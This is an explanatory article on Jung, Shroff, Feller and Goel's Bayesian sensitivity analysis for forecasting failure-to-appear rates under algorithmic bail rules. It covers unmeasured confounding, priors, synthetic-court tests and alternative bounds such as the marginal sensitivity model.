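# Sharad Goel and colleagues' Bayesian sensitivity analysis for evaluating algorithmic decision policies

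## Why court records cannot show what a new release rule would do

Bayesian sensitivity analysis for offline policy evaluation is a statistical method for forecasting what would happen if an algorithm's recommendations replaced people's decisions, when the only evidence is a record of those decisions. Jongbin Jung, Ravi Shroff, Avi Feller and Sharad Goel developed it and applied it to bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether a defendant must put up money to stay free before trial. The method gives a range rather than a single figure, to account for things judges knew about defendants that nobody recorded. The four described it in a preprint, *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018), and then in a shorter conference paper, *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Jung, Shroff and colleagues,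 2020).

The work grew out of *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (2020), in which Jung, Shroff and Goel, with Connor Concannon and Daniel Goldstein, built checklists that a judge could apply without a computer and tried them on bail records. That paper had circulated since 2017, so it is the older work despite its date. It already contained a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far an estimate moves if hidden information influenced the decisions. They adapted the analysis from a 1983 method by Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin.

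Sam Corbett-Davies, who did not co-write the Bayesian papers, co-wrote a companion paper on race and policing, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*. In it, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues use 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City to examine whether racial gaps in who gets frisked exceed what the chance of finding a weapon would justify. An early version used Rosenbaum and Rubin's method to check for hidden information. The revised version, which added Johann Gaebler as an author, uses a newer set of bounds instead.

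### The choice before the judge

After an arrest in the United States, a defendant usually appears in court for arraignment, where a prosecutor presents the charges. If the case continues, the judge either releases the defendant until trial on a promise to return, which is called release on recognizance (RoR), or sets bail, which makes release depend on collateral. Defendants who cannot raise the money may wait in jail or pay a bail bondsman to post it. The judge weighs these burdens against the chance of a failure to appear (FTA), which means missing at least one required court date.

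More than 400,000 people in American custody are awaiting trial, many of them held because they cannot afford bail, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Pretrial detention*. Some places have fully or partly given up money bail. Illinois was the first state to end it completely, according to *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026), a review of the change by the Coalition to End Money Bond, a campaign group. In Texas, a ruling left one county's cashless bail policy for minor offences in place, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*.

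A court that keeps money bail might instead consider an algorithm that uses the facts on file to recommend either release on recognizance (RoR) or bail. The court would first want a forecast of how many defendants would miss court dates under the new rule, because trying the rule out and counting the missed dates afterwards can be expensive or impractical. Jung and colleagues warn in the preprint that a court that relies on a poor forecast may take on far more flight risk than it expected.

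### Two outcomes for each defendant, one of them on record

A decision policy is a rule that assigns an action, here RoR or bail, to each case from its recorded features. Write X for those features, T for what the judge did (0 for RoR, 1 for bail) and π(X) for what the rule would do. Every defendant then has two potential outcomes. Y(0) is what would happen after RoR, and Y(1) is what would happen if the judge set bail. In both, a value of 1 means that the defendant fails to appear and 0 means that he or she attends. (The conference paper at one point describes Y as marking attendance, but its data section codes a failure as 1, and its formulas make sense only that way round.)

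The policy value is the average outcome if the court followed the rule in every case:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

Here that is the share of all defendants who would fail to appear. Estimating it from records of decisions that people made some other way is what researchers call offline policy evaluation. The share of defendants a rule would release is easy to find, since one only has to run the rule over old cases and count. The failure rate is harder, because the records hold just one of each defendant's two potential outcomes. It helps to split the policy value in two:

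V(π) = p · A + (1 − p) · D

Here p is the share of cases in which the rule and the judge agree, and A is the average of Y(T) over those cases. The rule would have led to the same outcomes for those defendants as the judge's decisions did, so A can be calculated from court records. D is the average of Y(1 − T), the outcome of the action the judge did not take, over the cases where the rule and the judge differ. Those outcomes never occurred, so D has to be estimated.

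The usual tool is a direct outcome model, a prediction model that fills in the gaps from similar cases. It learns the risk of failure after RoR from the people whom judges released, and the risk after bail from the people for whom judges set bail. Jung and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic in the checklist paper with five invented defendants:

| Defendant | Rule | Judge | Missed court? | Estimated FTA if RoR | Estimated FTA if bail | Figure that enters the average |
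|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoR | RoR | No | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | Bail | Bail | Yes | 80% | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | Bail | RoR | Yes | 90% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 4 | RoR | Bail | No | 30% | 25% | 0.30 |
| 5 | RoR | RoR | No | 20% | 15% | 0 |

The rule and the judge agree on defendants 1, 2 and 5, so the forecast uses their observed outcomes of 0, 1 and 0. Defendant 3 missed court after the judge released him, but the rule would have set bail, so the 70% estimate replaces his observed outcome. The judge set bail for defendant 4, whom the rule would have released, so the forecast uses the 30% estimate. The total is 2.0, and dividing by five gives a forecast FTA rate of 40%. The judges in this example also had two failures in five, so the rule looks no better or worse than they did. That comparison depends on two estimates of outcomes that nobody observed. If defendant 4's true risk after release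 were 60% instead of 30%, the forecast would rise to 46%.

Defendants often stay in jail when a judge sets bail, and people in jail have little opportunity to skip court. A rule that demanded bail from everybody would therefore tend to score well if judged only by how often defendants fail to appear, which is why the papers always plot that rate against the share of defendants released.

### What the estimates take for granted

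Filling the gaps this way requires an assumption called ignorability: among people with the same recorded features, the judge's decision is unrelated to their potential outcomes. In symbols,

Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ T | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". If ignorability holds, the defendants whom judges released can stand in for those with matching files who had to post bail, and the other way about.

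This can be true even if a harsh judge and a lenient one would treat the same defendant differently, as long as their temperaments are unrelated to whether the defendant would turn up. The problem is an unmeasured confounder, which is unrecorded information that affects both the decision and the outcome. In the preprint's example, a defendant who seems responsible in the courtroom may be more likely to get RoR and also more likely to come back, but the data don't record his demeanour. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which studies a risk score that judges see before they decide, suggests that the length of time the arrested person has lived in the community could be another confounder.

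Suppose two defendants have matching files, and the judge releases the one who seems reliable and sets bail for the one who does not. If the judge reads people correctly even some of the time, the defendants with bail are riskier than their files suggest. A direct outcome model has learned about release only from people who made the better impression, so it puts the risk of releasing the others too low. The reverse error affects the people who went free. The model has learned about bail from the riskier group, and it overstates how often the safer group would fail to appear with bail set. A rule that releases almost everyone will thus look safer on paper than it would prove in court, and a rule that sets bail for almost everyone will look worse than it is. (All this presumes that judges' hunches point the right way. If judges trusted a cue that in fact went with reliability and set bail on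 the strength of it, the errors would change sign.)

The error can be large. In a stylised example from the preprint, Jung and colleagues suppose that young men make up 40% of defendants and have a 20% chance of failing to appear if released. Young women make up 10% and have a 5% chance. The other half are older men and women, who all have a 10% chance. Judges see both age and gender, set bail for the young men and release everyone else. The young people released are therefore all women, but an analyst whose data include age and not gender can't see this, and concludes that young defendants have a 5% risk and older ones 10%. The true risk for young defendants is 17%, so the analyst ranks the two groups in the wrong order and might recommend releasing the riskier one.

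In the same example, the analyst would predict that 7.5% of defendants would fail to appear if everyone were released, when the true rate is 13.5%. Nothing in the analyst's data would look wrong. Jung and colleagues consider a reversed ranking unlikely in practice, because it requires quite large differences between groups in how much risk varies within each group. But a forecast can be far off even when the ranking is right.

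### The bail records and the forecast

All three bail papers use the same random sample of 200,000 adult cases arraigned between 2010 and 2015, from a large urban prosecutor's office that none of them names. The researchers kept the cases that involved nonviolent offences and had complete and accurate records, which left about 165,000 (165,055 in the preprint). The sample excludes cases in which the defendant took a plea deal at arraignment, because those needed no release decision. Each case has 64 features, 49 about the charges and 15 about the defendant, such as age and prior arrests. Flight risk was the only legally relevant risk in that jurisdiction. Many other jurisdictions also let judges consider whether a defendant might commit a new crime, so a forecast there would have to cover that outcome too.

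Judges released 69% of these defendants on their own recognizance, and 15% of that group failed to appear in court. Judges set bail for the other 31%, of whom 45% eventually got out. Counting those who stayed in jail, 9% of the bail group failed to appear. The overall failure-to-appear rate was 13%.

The 9% failure rate for the bail group counts everyone in it, including the more than half who never got out. If nearly all the failures came from the 45% who did, about one in five of those people missed a court date, compared with 15% of the people whom judges released without bail. Judges therefore seem to have set bail for riskier defendants, at least to some degree. These totals cannot show whether judges identified those defendants from facts in the file, which a model can adjust for, or from something else.

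The forecast that the Bayesian work later tests comes from the checklist paper. The researchers first produced a rule with five features, including unstable housing and the type of defence attorney, but judged that some of these could be open to challenge. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, they kept two, age and prior failures to appear. A defendant gets 3 points for being 18 to 20, 2 points from 21 to 30, 1 point from 31 to 50, and none from 51 on. One prior failure to appear adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The rule recommends release on recognizance for anyone whose total is below 3.5. A 25-year-old with one failure to appear scores 4 and would face bail, while a 35-year-old with the same history scores 3 and would be released.

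Jung and colleagues built the rule on one third of the cases, fitted a direct outcome model on another third, and made the forecast on the last. They left race out of the rule but included it in the outcome model, reasoning that using race to make decisions is legally problematic but that evaluating those decisions often requires it. Under ignorability, the rule would release 79% of defendants with an FTA rate of 13.0%, compared with 13.3% under the judges. The rule also performed nearly as well as machine-learning models given all 64 features.

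Goel and colleagues describe this as detaining a third fewer defendants while slightly improving court attendance. The one-third drop is in the share of defendants who face bail, from 31% to 21%, rather than in the share detained, since some of those people would have paid and gone home. The forecast for bail is reliable because it comes from applying the rule to the case files and counting who would face bail.

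The 0.3-point improvement in attendance is much more sensitive to error. To raise the release rate from 69% to 79%, the rule must release people for whom judges set bail, and they must make up at least a tenth of all defendants. These are the people most likely to be riskier than their records suggest. If their true failure rate after release were three percentage points above the model's estimate, and every other estimate were right, the whole improvement would vanish (a tenth of three points is 0.3). The rule also sets bail for some people whom judges released. The model's error for them should run in the opposite direction and offset part of the loss, though the records do not show how much. A court might reasonably accept a few more missed dates in exchange for setting bail for a third fewer defendants, but to decide, it needs some idea of how many more missed dates there could be.

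## How the method models what judges knew but did not record

Nobody can recover what judges noticed but did not record, so a sensitivity analysis has to start from an assumption about it. Such analyses go back at least to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and others on smoking and lung cancer. Analysts accept that hidden factors exist and ask how strong they must be to overturn a conclusion, as Zhang and Small (2026) explain in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*.

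### A yes/no trait with four settings

Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 method treats the hidden information as a single yes/no trait, written u. When Jung and colleagues adapted it for the checklist paper, they suggested that u might indicate that a defendant is sympathetic. They assume that ignorability would hold if the file also recorded u. The analyst picks four numbers: the share of defendants who have the trait, its effect on the judge's decision, its effect on FTA after RoR, and its effect on FTA when the judge sets bail. Each effect is on the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

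Suppose judges release 70% of a group of defendants with identical files, and 15% of those released fail to appear. Suppose also that half the group has the unrecorded trait, which doubles the odds that a judge releases a defendant and halves the odds that a released defendant fails to appear.

The release rates in the two halves must average 70%, and their odds must differ by a factor of two. Only one pair of rates fits: 77.2% with the trait and 62.8% without it. By Bayes's rule, 55.1% of the released defendants then have the trait, against 38.0% of those facing bail. The 15% failure rate among the released must likewise be a blend of two rates whose odds differ by a factor of two, which makes them 11.0% with the trait and 19.9% without. Nobody saw how the bail group would have behaved after release, but the same two rates apply to it in a different mix:

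0.380 × 11.0% + 0.620 × 19.9% = 16.5%

A direct outcome model would have put that figure at 15%. Other settings lead to other answers:

| Assumed effect of the trait, which half the group has | Implied FTA rate if judges had released the bail group |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Doubles the odds of RoR, halves the odds of FTA | 16.5% |
| Triples the odds of RoR, cuts the odds of FTA to a third | 18.7% |
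| Doubles the odds of RoR, doubles the odds of FTA | 13.6% |

Every row reproduces the 70% release rate and the 15% failure rate exactly, so more records of the same kind would not help anyone choose between the rows.

Jung and colleagues therefore tried many settings and kept the lowest and highest forecast for each rule. In the milder round, they assumed that the trait doubled the odds of RoR. They let it double the odds of FTA, halve them or leave them unchanged, separately for RoR and for bail, and varied its prevalence from 10% to 90%, which made 81 combinations. The forecast FTA rate for a given rule typically varied by only half a percentage point. When they used factors of three instead of two, it varied by about one point, and they concluded that their findings were robust.

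Even so, a one-point range is wide enough that the forecast 0.3-point improvement in attendance may not be real. The sweep also assumes that the trait is equally common and has the same effects among all defendants, whatever their files contain. The paper offers no evidence that a factor of two or three is about right for judges.

### The Bayesian model

A sweep treats far-fetched combinations of settings the same as plausible ones. A Bayesian analyst instead gives each setting a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values before seeing the data, and then averages over the settings. Lawrence McCandless, Paul Gustafson and Adrian Levy did this in 2007 for hidden confounders in observational studies. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) places their work among the Bayesian answers to questions that data alone cannot settle. Jung and colleagues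 wrote in the preprint that they knew of no earlier Bayesian method for evaluating policies.

Goel and colleagues' model starts from three ordinary predictions for each defendant: the risk of FTA after RoR, μ̂₀(x); the risk of FTA with bail set, μ̂₁(x); and the propensity score ê(x), the probability that the judge sets bail. They estimate all three with logistic regression on one part of the data. Both risk estimates assume ignorability, so they are probably inaccurate, but the model uses all three predictions only to summarize the defendant's file, reducing 64 features to three numbers.

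They then take a separate set of 10,000 cases, rank them by μ̂₀(x) and divide them into K bins of about equal size. With K = 10, each bin holds 1,000 defendants of similar estimated risk. Three equations apply within each bin:

logit Pr(Y(0) = 1) = α₀ + α₁ · μ̂₀(x) + αᵤ · u

logit Pr(Y(1) = 1) = β₀ + β₁ · μ̂₁(x) + βᵤ · u

logit Pr(T = 1) = γ₀ + γ₁ · ê(x) + γᵤ · u

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The hidden variable u is now a continuous score that represents everything relevant that the judge saw but the file lacks. Its three coefficients, αᵤ, βᵤ and γᵤ, measure the strength of the confounding. If αᵤ is 0.69, for example, each one-unit rise in u doubles the odds of FTA after release. If γᵤ were zero, the hidden information would not affect the decision and ignorability would hold. Each coefficient has a separate value in every bin, so hidden information can matter more at some levels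 of risk than at others.

Each defendant's u has an N(0, 1) prior, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since u has no natural units, this sets its scale. The coefficients have what statisticians call random-walk priors. For α₀ the prior is:

α₀ in bin 1 ~ N(0, 1)

α₀ in bin j ~ N(α₀ in bin j − 1, τ²)

τ ~ N₊(0, 1)

where N₊(0, 1) is the positive half of the bell curve. Each bin's coefficient stays near its neighbour's, and τ governs how near. The purpose is to stop the results from depending heavily on the exact number of bins.

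Software then draws repeatedly from the posterior, the joint distribution of all the unknowns given the data and the priors. With ten bins, each draw includes 90 coefficients and 10,000 values of u, and Jung and colleagues kept the set of cases small to limit the computing. In any one draw, defendants who faced bail tend to have higher values of u, as do those who missed court. The analyst uses the equations to generate an outcome for the action the judge did not take, then averages those outcomes with the observed ones, as in the ordinary forecast, to get one policy value per draw. The middle 95% of these values form a 95% credible interval, a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model and the priors are right.

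### Which way the hidden information points

The priors also force αᵤ, βᵤ and γᵤ to be positive, so a higher u always makes bail more likely and makes FTA more likely under both actions. Jung and colleagues think of u as flight risk that the judge can see and the analyst cannot. They say the constraint isn't strictly necessary but makes the posterior easier to estimate.

The constraint is partly harmless, because reversing the sign of u and of all three coefficients leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so one has to pick a direction. But it also rules out every case in which hidden information pushes bail and FTA in opposite directions. Under this model, the people who faced bail can only be riskier than their files suggest, and the people who went free can only be safer. The checklist paper's sweep allowed the trait to move FTA either way.

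The assumption is sensible if judges are mostly estimating flight risk and do so better than chance. It could fail if they consider other things. Jung and colleagues note in the checklist paper that judges may also consider public safety or whether a defendant can afford bail, even where the law recognises only flight risk. For example, a judge might set bail for a man who seems dangerous but has a steady job and a family nearby. The hidden information is then associated with more bail and less FTA. Or a judge might spare a poor defendant from bail out of sympathy, and the defendant might later miss court because he can't afford the bus fare. In both cases, a model with the sign constraint would move the forecast the wrong way.

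The constraint on βᵤ, the effect on FTA when the judge sets bail, raises a separate difficulty. If judges set higher bail for people they distrust, those people will be more likely to stay in jail and therefore *less* likely to fail to appear when bail is set, even though they would be more likely to do so after release. The constraint excludes this pattern. The preprint suggests that an analyst could at least examine the problem by modeling the amount of bail instead of a yes/no decision, but the bail application does not do this.

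### Where the strength of confounding comes from

Jung and colleagues write that the Bayesian framework "largely obviates the need to explicitly set sensitivity parameters". If so, a court would not have to guess how much its judges know. But the four rows of the table above fit the same records equally well, so that information has to come from somewhere other than the records. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no free lunch". In the preprint, they attribute the missing information to the form of the model and to the priors. In the conference paper, they mainly emphasize the number of bins, which they choose by simulation, and warn that the intervals will suffer if the model of confounding is unreasonable for the application.

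A model's assumed form can produce an unwarranted estimate of the strength of confounding from data that seemed to contain no information about it. *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (Franks, D'Amour and Feller, 2018) shows this with an example in which a hidden yes/no trait shifts a numerical outcome, such as a test score. (Avi Feller also co-wrote the Bayesian bail papers.) Suppose that scores follow one bell curve among people with the trait and another among people without it. Scores in the treated and untreated groups will then each follow a mixture of the two curves. Under that assumption, the trait's effect on the outcome can be estimated from the distance between the humps, and its link to treatment from their relative heights.

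The measurement depends entirely on the assumption of bell curves. Scores might have two humps for reasons unrelated to who got treated. When Franks and colleagues tried different strengths of confounding in a simulation, most of the resulting models fitted the observed data so badly that a competent analyst would have discarded them. An analyst could even "reject" ignorability this way, though nobody can test ignorability from the data without such extra assumptions. Franks and colleagues mention a clinical trial with dropout in which researchers considered a model of this sort but abandoned it, because a good fit to the data implied an implausibly large selection bias.

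This objection mostly doesn't apply to bail. Because the outcome is yes or no, the records give a single failure rate for released defendants with a given file, with no humps to suggest a value for u. Any clue about u has to come from how that rate changes between files, and the model can fit those changes without u because each bin has its own coefficients. Franks and colleagues say in a footnote that the confounding parameters in the bail model depend only weakly on the observed data, because the outcome is binary and the parameters vary smoothly across recorded features. Jung and colleagues cite the same work to defend their bins.

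This defence weakens another advantage that Jung and colleagues claim for the Bayesian method, which is that it automatically excludes values of the hidden variables that the data do not support. If the data have little bearing on the strength of confounding, they cannot exclude much, and the results depend largely on the prior, which is quite specific. In the lowest-risk bin, αᵤ, βᵤ and γᵤ each follow the positive half of an N(0, 1) curve, which has a median of 0.67. Before seeing any data, the model therefore assigns about a 50% chance that a one-standard-deviation rise in u at least doubles the odds of bail, and the same chance for the odds of FTA. It assigns a 5% chance that the odds rise more than sevenfold.

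The Bayesian model's default prior favors stronger confounding than the sweep considered. The sweep's more extreme setting has a yes/no trait triple the odds. If half of defendants have the trait, "no" and "yes" are two standard deviations apart, so tripling the odds is equivalent to multiplying them by about 1.7 per standard deviation. The prior median for that multiplier is about 2. The random walk tends to raise it further in the other bins, because a coefficient that cannot fall below zero has more room to drift up than down. An analyst who uses these defaults is therefore still making an assumption about the strength of confounding, but it is less visible than in the sweep.

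In the preprint, Jung and colleagues report nearly identical results on the real data for different values of K and different priors on τ, the step size of the random walk. They did not vary the N₊(0, 1) prior in the lowest-risk bin. It would be more informative to halve and double the scale of that prior and see how far the interval moves, or to show how much the data shifted αᵤ, βᵤ and γᵤ from their prior distributions. *When Is a Sensitivity Parameter Exactly That?* (Gustafson and McCandless, 2018) defines a "pure" sensitivity parameter for Bayesian work and offers a diagnostic for how far a model departs from that definition. A similar diagnostic would suit the bail model well.

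### A bound that the policymaker chooses

Some methods put the choice in the open. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, has one parameter, Λ (lambda), that limits how much hidden information can sway the decision. If e(x) is the probability of bail given the file and e(x, u) is the probability given the file and everything else the judge knew, the model requires that:

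1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

The judge's private knowledge can multiply or divide the odds of bail by at most Λ. When Λ is 1, that knowledge has no effect on the odds, which is the ignorability assumption. The hidden information can have any number of parts and can predict the outcome arbitrarily well. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) describes how the analyst considers every pattern of confounding within the bound and reports the policy value under the worst one, which for a court would be the highest failure-to-appear (FTA) rate.

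In the invented group above, judges set bail for 30% of defendants. With Λ = 2, a judge's private knowledge could put an individual's chance of bail anywhere from 18% to 46%. In the worst case, the bail group would have an FTA rate of 30% if released, twice the rate among those whom judges released. The trait that doubled the odds of RoR in the worked example is milder and fits within a Λ of about 1.45. The worst case at 1.45 is still 21.7%, compared with 16.5% in the example. It is higher because it allows the judge's hidden information to perfectly predict who will miss court, while the trait in the example only halved the odds of missing court.

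Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use this model to choose policies as well as to evaluate them. They let policymakers set Λ according to their beliefs about hidden confounding, but suggest ways to inform that choice. One is to drop each recorded feature in turn, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume that the hidden information matters about as much. Another is to compare the results with bounds from a more credible source, such as a study that randomised who was eligible for a programme.

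The choice of method can change what a policymaker should do. In data from a US job-training study, a method that assumes ignorability would recommend training nearly everyone. As Λ rises, Jin and colleagues' recommended rule narrows to people with more education and lower past earnings. In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, the ordinary method would recommend enrolling no children, whereas theirs prioritises children from poorer families whose mothers have less schooling.

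### Priors from outside evidence

Worst cases can be so unlikely that they are of little use. Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, using a comparison of two diabetes drugs for weight loss. A worst-case analysis of who might take the drugs produced a population in which many patients had both low blood-sugar readings and high weight, which is quite different from real diabetic populations in health survey data.

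Their alternative covers all the changes to an assumption that would reverse a study's conclusion. It scores each change from near 0 (drastic) to 1 (negligible) and averages the scores using a prior. They base the prior on evidence where they can. They judged which mixes of patients were realistic from a large hospital dataset, and which outcomes were realistic from published subgroup results for one of the drugs.

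Dhawan and colleagues could not do this for hidden confounding. They acknowledge that nobody observes the quantities such a prior would describe, so they set it themselves. They worked with a ratio that, for bail, would compare the FTA rate after release for defendants who faced bail with the rate for defendants who had the same file but went free. In the worked example, the ratio is 16.5% divided by 15%, or 1.1. Their priors were bell curves centred on 1, which means no confounding, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5 and negative values cut off.

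For confounding, the worst-case scores were 0.98 or 0.99 whichever patient characteristics the analysis considered, which would suggest that almost any hidden factor could overturn the finding. The scores under the prior were much lower, from 0.56 to 0.61, and the prior probability of a reversal was between 31% and 42%. These figures depend on the bell curves used for the prior. Dhawan and colleagues warn that a badly chosen prior can make a decision look more robust than it is, and they recommend that analysts document how they chose it and also report a worst-case analysis.

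## Tests on synthetic cases and results on real ones

Nobody can check the model's bands against court records, because the outcomes the model fills in never happened. Doctors who predict recovery face the same obstacle. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that statistical corrections for missing outcomes do not supply a true answer for patients whose recovery nobody observes. Jung and colleagues therefore created an artificial court in which they knew both outcomes for every defendant, hid part of the data from their method, and checked whether its bands contained the right answer.

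### The artificial court

Jung and colleagues fitted the model to the 165,055 real cases, using all 64 features, to estimate three probabilities for each defendant. They then used these probabilities to draw two outcomes and a decision at random. In the synthetic data, a man with estimates of 20%, 8% and 40% would have a 20% chance of missing court if released, a separate 8% chance of missing court if bail was set, and a 40% chance of having bail set. Because the synthetic data include both outcomes for every defendant, anyone can find a rule's true policy value by counting.

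Ignorability holds in this court as long as the analyst sees all 64 features, because the decision given those features is a weighted coin flip. The researchers created confounding by deleting features. One version of the data kept only age, another kept age and gender, and another kept age, gender and the number of prior FTAs. When prior FTAs are missing, the synthetic judges still set bail more often for people who have skipped court before, and those people still skip court more often, but the analyst cannot see that history. The researchers also deleted the outcome of whichever action the synthetic judge did not take. They then ran their whole procedure on each version, with release rules that could use only the remaining features.

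The bands covered the true policy values in all three versions. They were widest when the analyst saw only age and narrowest when the analyst also saw gender and prior FTAs. The preprint also includes a harder test, estimating the effect of bail separately for groups defined by age, gender and prior FTAs, and the intervals contained the true effect for almost all groups.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. All three versions come from one synthetic population, so the true FTA rate from releasing everybody is the same each time. The rules along each curve also overlap heavily, so a band that covers the truth for one rule will probably cover it for neighbouring rules. Well-calibrated 95% intervals should miss the truth about one time in twenty, and three successes can't show whether these intervals are well calibrated or too wide. Checking that would take many synthetic populations,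 preferably from more than one court.

Real judges may treat two defendants with identical files differently because of something they noticed in the courtroom. The simulation replaces all of this unexplained variation with chance, which removes whatever the judges privately knew. The hidden information in the simulation consists instead of recorded facts, such as charges and prior arrests, that are deliberately withheld from the analysis.

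Statisticians often gauge how much hidden factors could matter by comparing them with recorded ones. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, build this comparison into the sensitivity analysis because the usual measures of hidden confounding are hard to interpret. The comparison works only if the two kinds of factor are alike. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity*, a study of adolescent mental health that drops each recorded confounder in turn, explicitly assumes that a hidden confounder has an impact comparable to that of a measured one. A defendant's demeanour may matter much less than a criminal record. It may also mislead the judge, whereas a history of missed court dates does predict more of them. The synthetic court is therefore a fairly favourable test for a model that assumes hidden information raises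 the chances of bail and failure to appear together.

### How many cases to put in a bin

The two Bayesian papers differ on how much the number of bins, K, matters. The preprint's results are nearly identical for different values of K, which suggests that K matters little. In the conference paper, Jung and colleagues treat the number of cases per bin as controlling how much confounding the model allows for. With fewer cases per bin, the model allows for more confounding and the bands are wider. They chose 1,000 cases per bin because the bands then covered the truth in the synthetic data. This gave K = 10 for the 10,000 real test cases.

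Goel and colleagues also found that, across a wide range of bin sizes, the 95% intervals narrowed on average as the bins grew. The intervals covered the truth at every bin size they tried, so coverage is adequate with 1,000 cases per bin but gives no reason to prefer 1,000 to 100. A court would prefer 1,000 to smaller bins because the intervals are narrower.

On the real data, however, the conference paper reports qualitatively similar results for K = 5 and K = 100, and its appendix states that the choice of K does not substantially affect the results. Each bin holds 2,000 cases when K = 5 and 100 cases when K = 100, so the bands should have changed noticeably if bin size governed the amount of confounding.

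Sample size may explain the discrepancy. The chart of interval widths uses a dataset of 1,000 cases, where 100 bins would hold ten people each and putting 1,000 cases in each bin would leave a single bin. Ten people are too few to estimate nine coefficients well, so the priors dominate. With 10,000 cases, even 100 bins hold 100 people each. Neither paper tests this explanation, but repeating the width measurements on 10,000 cases would.

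Whatever the cause, an analyst with data like these cannot rely on K to adjust the assumed confounding, which leaves mainly the priors on αᵤ, βᵤ and γᵤ. The simulation offers some support for the default priors, since they worked with three different amounts of information hidden. It doesn't show that they suit a real court, where nobody knows how much information is missing.

### Comparisons with other methods

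Jung and colleagues ran the older sweep from the checklist paper on the same three synthetic datasets, using both of its ranges, with factors of two and three. The bands often missed the true policy values. They also stayed about the same width however much the researchers had hidden, so an analyst would have to retune the settings for each dataset.

This weakens the checklist paper's robustness claim, which rests on those two ranges. Jung, Shroff and Goel, who also co-wrote the checklist paper, reported the sweep's failures in the 2018 preprint and presented them again in February 2020. In the checklist paper's final revision, dated March 2020, Jung and colleagues still conclude from the sweep that their findings seem robust to hidden differences between defendants.

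The claim is defensible because the synthetic tests are much harsher than the real situation. They leave the analyst with at most three features, while the real records have 64. In the checklist paper's data, judges released between 77% and 85% of defendants with no prior FTA, depending on age, but only 33% to 56% of those with two or more. Within each age group, the odds of release were therefore roughly four to eight times as high for defendants with no prior FTA as for those with two or more. When the researchers hid prior FTAs, they hid a factor stronger than any the sweep allows for, so it is unsurprising that the sweep's bands were too narrow.

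Factors of two or three might be enough for the real forecast if nothing judges notice in person matters as much as a history of missed court dates, which is already in the file. That may well be true, but the checklist paper gives no evidence for it, and the failures on synthetic cases show that these factors are not a safe default.

The Bayesian bands widened as the researchers hid more features, and the reason is not obvious, since yes/no outcomes reveal so little about the strength of confounding. One possible reason is that a rule based on age alone agrees with the judges less often, so the model has to fill in more outcomes. But that would also have widened the sweep's bands, which barely changed. A court could take a narrow band on real data as reassurance if the bands widen because the model detects hidden information, but a narrow band would mean much less if the widening is a side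 effect of having fewer features. Jung and colleagues do not investigate which explanation is correct.

Jung and colleagues also compared their method with two Bayesian methods for estimating an average treatment effect, which here is the failure-to-appear rate if every defendant faced bail minus the rate if every defendant went free. The two were a method from a 2017 paper by McCandless and Gustafson and TreatSens, a software package by Vincent Dorie and others, which the researchers ran with two priors on the hidden variable. The true effect fell near the edge of TreatSens's 95% intervals but near the middle of those from their own method. McCandless and Gustafson's method produced substantially wider intervals than theirs did. The researchers call this a particularly strong test because one might expect a general method to do worse than methods designed for this one quantity.

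The comparison is less demanding than it sounds because the true effect is the same in all three datasets. Deleting features changes what the analyst knows, not the outcomes. TreatSens also has a somewhat different purpose. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* describes it as a tool for finding how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to cancel an apparent effect, and notes that using it requires knowledge of the subject. For continuous outcomes, models of its type also have the bell-curve problem that Franks and colleagues describe. The result shows little more than that the bail model can compete with these tools on data like these.

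### The forecast for real defendants

For the forecast on real data, Jung and colleagues built a family of rules on about 77,500 cases. Each rule releases everyone whose estimated FTA risk after release is at or below a cutoff, such as 10%, and sets bail for the rest. They fitted the three predictions on another 77,500 cases and ran the Bayesian model on the remaining 10,000. As the cutoff rises, the rules go from setting bail for almost everyone to releasing almost everyone, which gives a curve of FTA rates against release rates. Unlike the two-feature checklist, these rules use all the recorded features.

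The forecast that assumes ignorability lies below the bands for rules that release nearly everybody and above them for rules that set bail for nearly everybody. One would expect this pattern if judges had set bail for people who were riskier than their files suggest. The priors make the pattern almost inevitable, however, because they require hidden information to push bail and failure to appear in the same direction. The forecast's position outside the 95% interval is therefore not evidence that judges acted this way. The chart shows how far the forecast would move if the assumption about hidden information is right.

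The bands also widen as the rules depart from current practice. Judges released 69% of defendants, so a rule that releases everyone differs from their decisions in 31% of cases, and a rule that sets bail for everyone differs in 69%. The model has to estimate the outcome in each of those cases, so forecasts for modest changes to current practice rely more on observed outcomes.

The most important result for a court is that some rules release more defendants than the judges did and have a lower overall FTA rate, even after the model allows for hidden information. Jung and colleagues describe these rules as substantially better than current practice, but they present the result as a chart and do not state the size of the improvement or give an interval for any particular rule. The constraint on the direction of confounding makes the finding somewhat more cautious because it raises the estimated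 risk of people a rule would newly release. It also lowers the estimated risk of those who would newly face bail, which offsets part of this effect.

The Bayesian papers do not evaluate the two-feature checklist, whose forecast improvement was only 0.3 percentage points. A court considering it would not know whether that improvement remains after accounting for unmeasured confounding. The court would need to run the model on the checklist, which would be easy with the same data.

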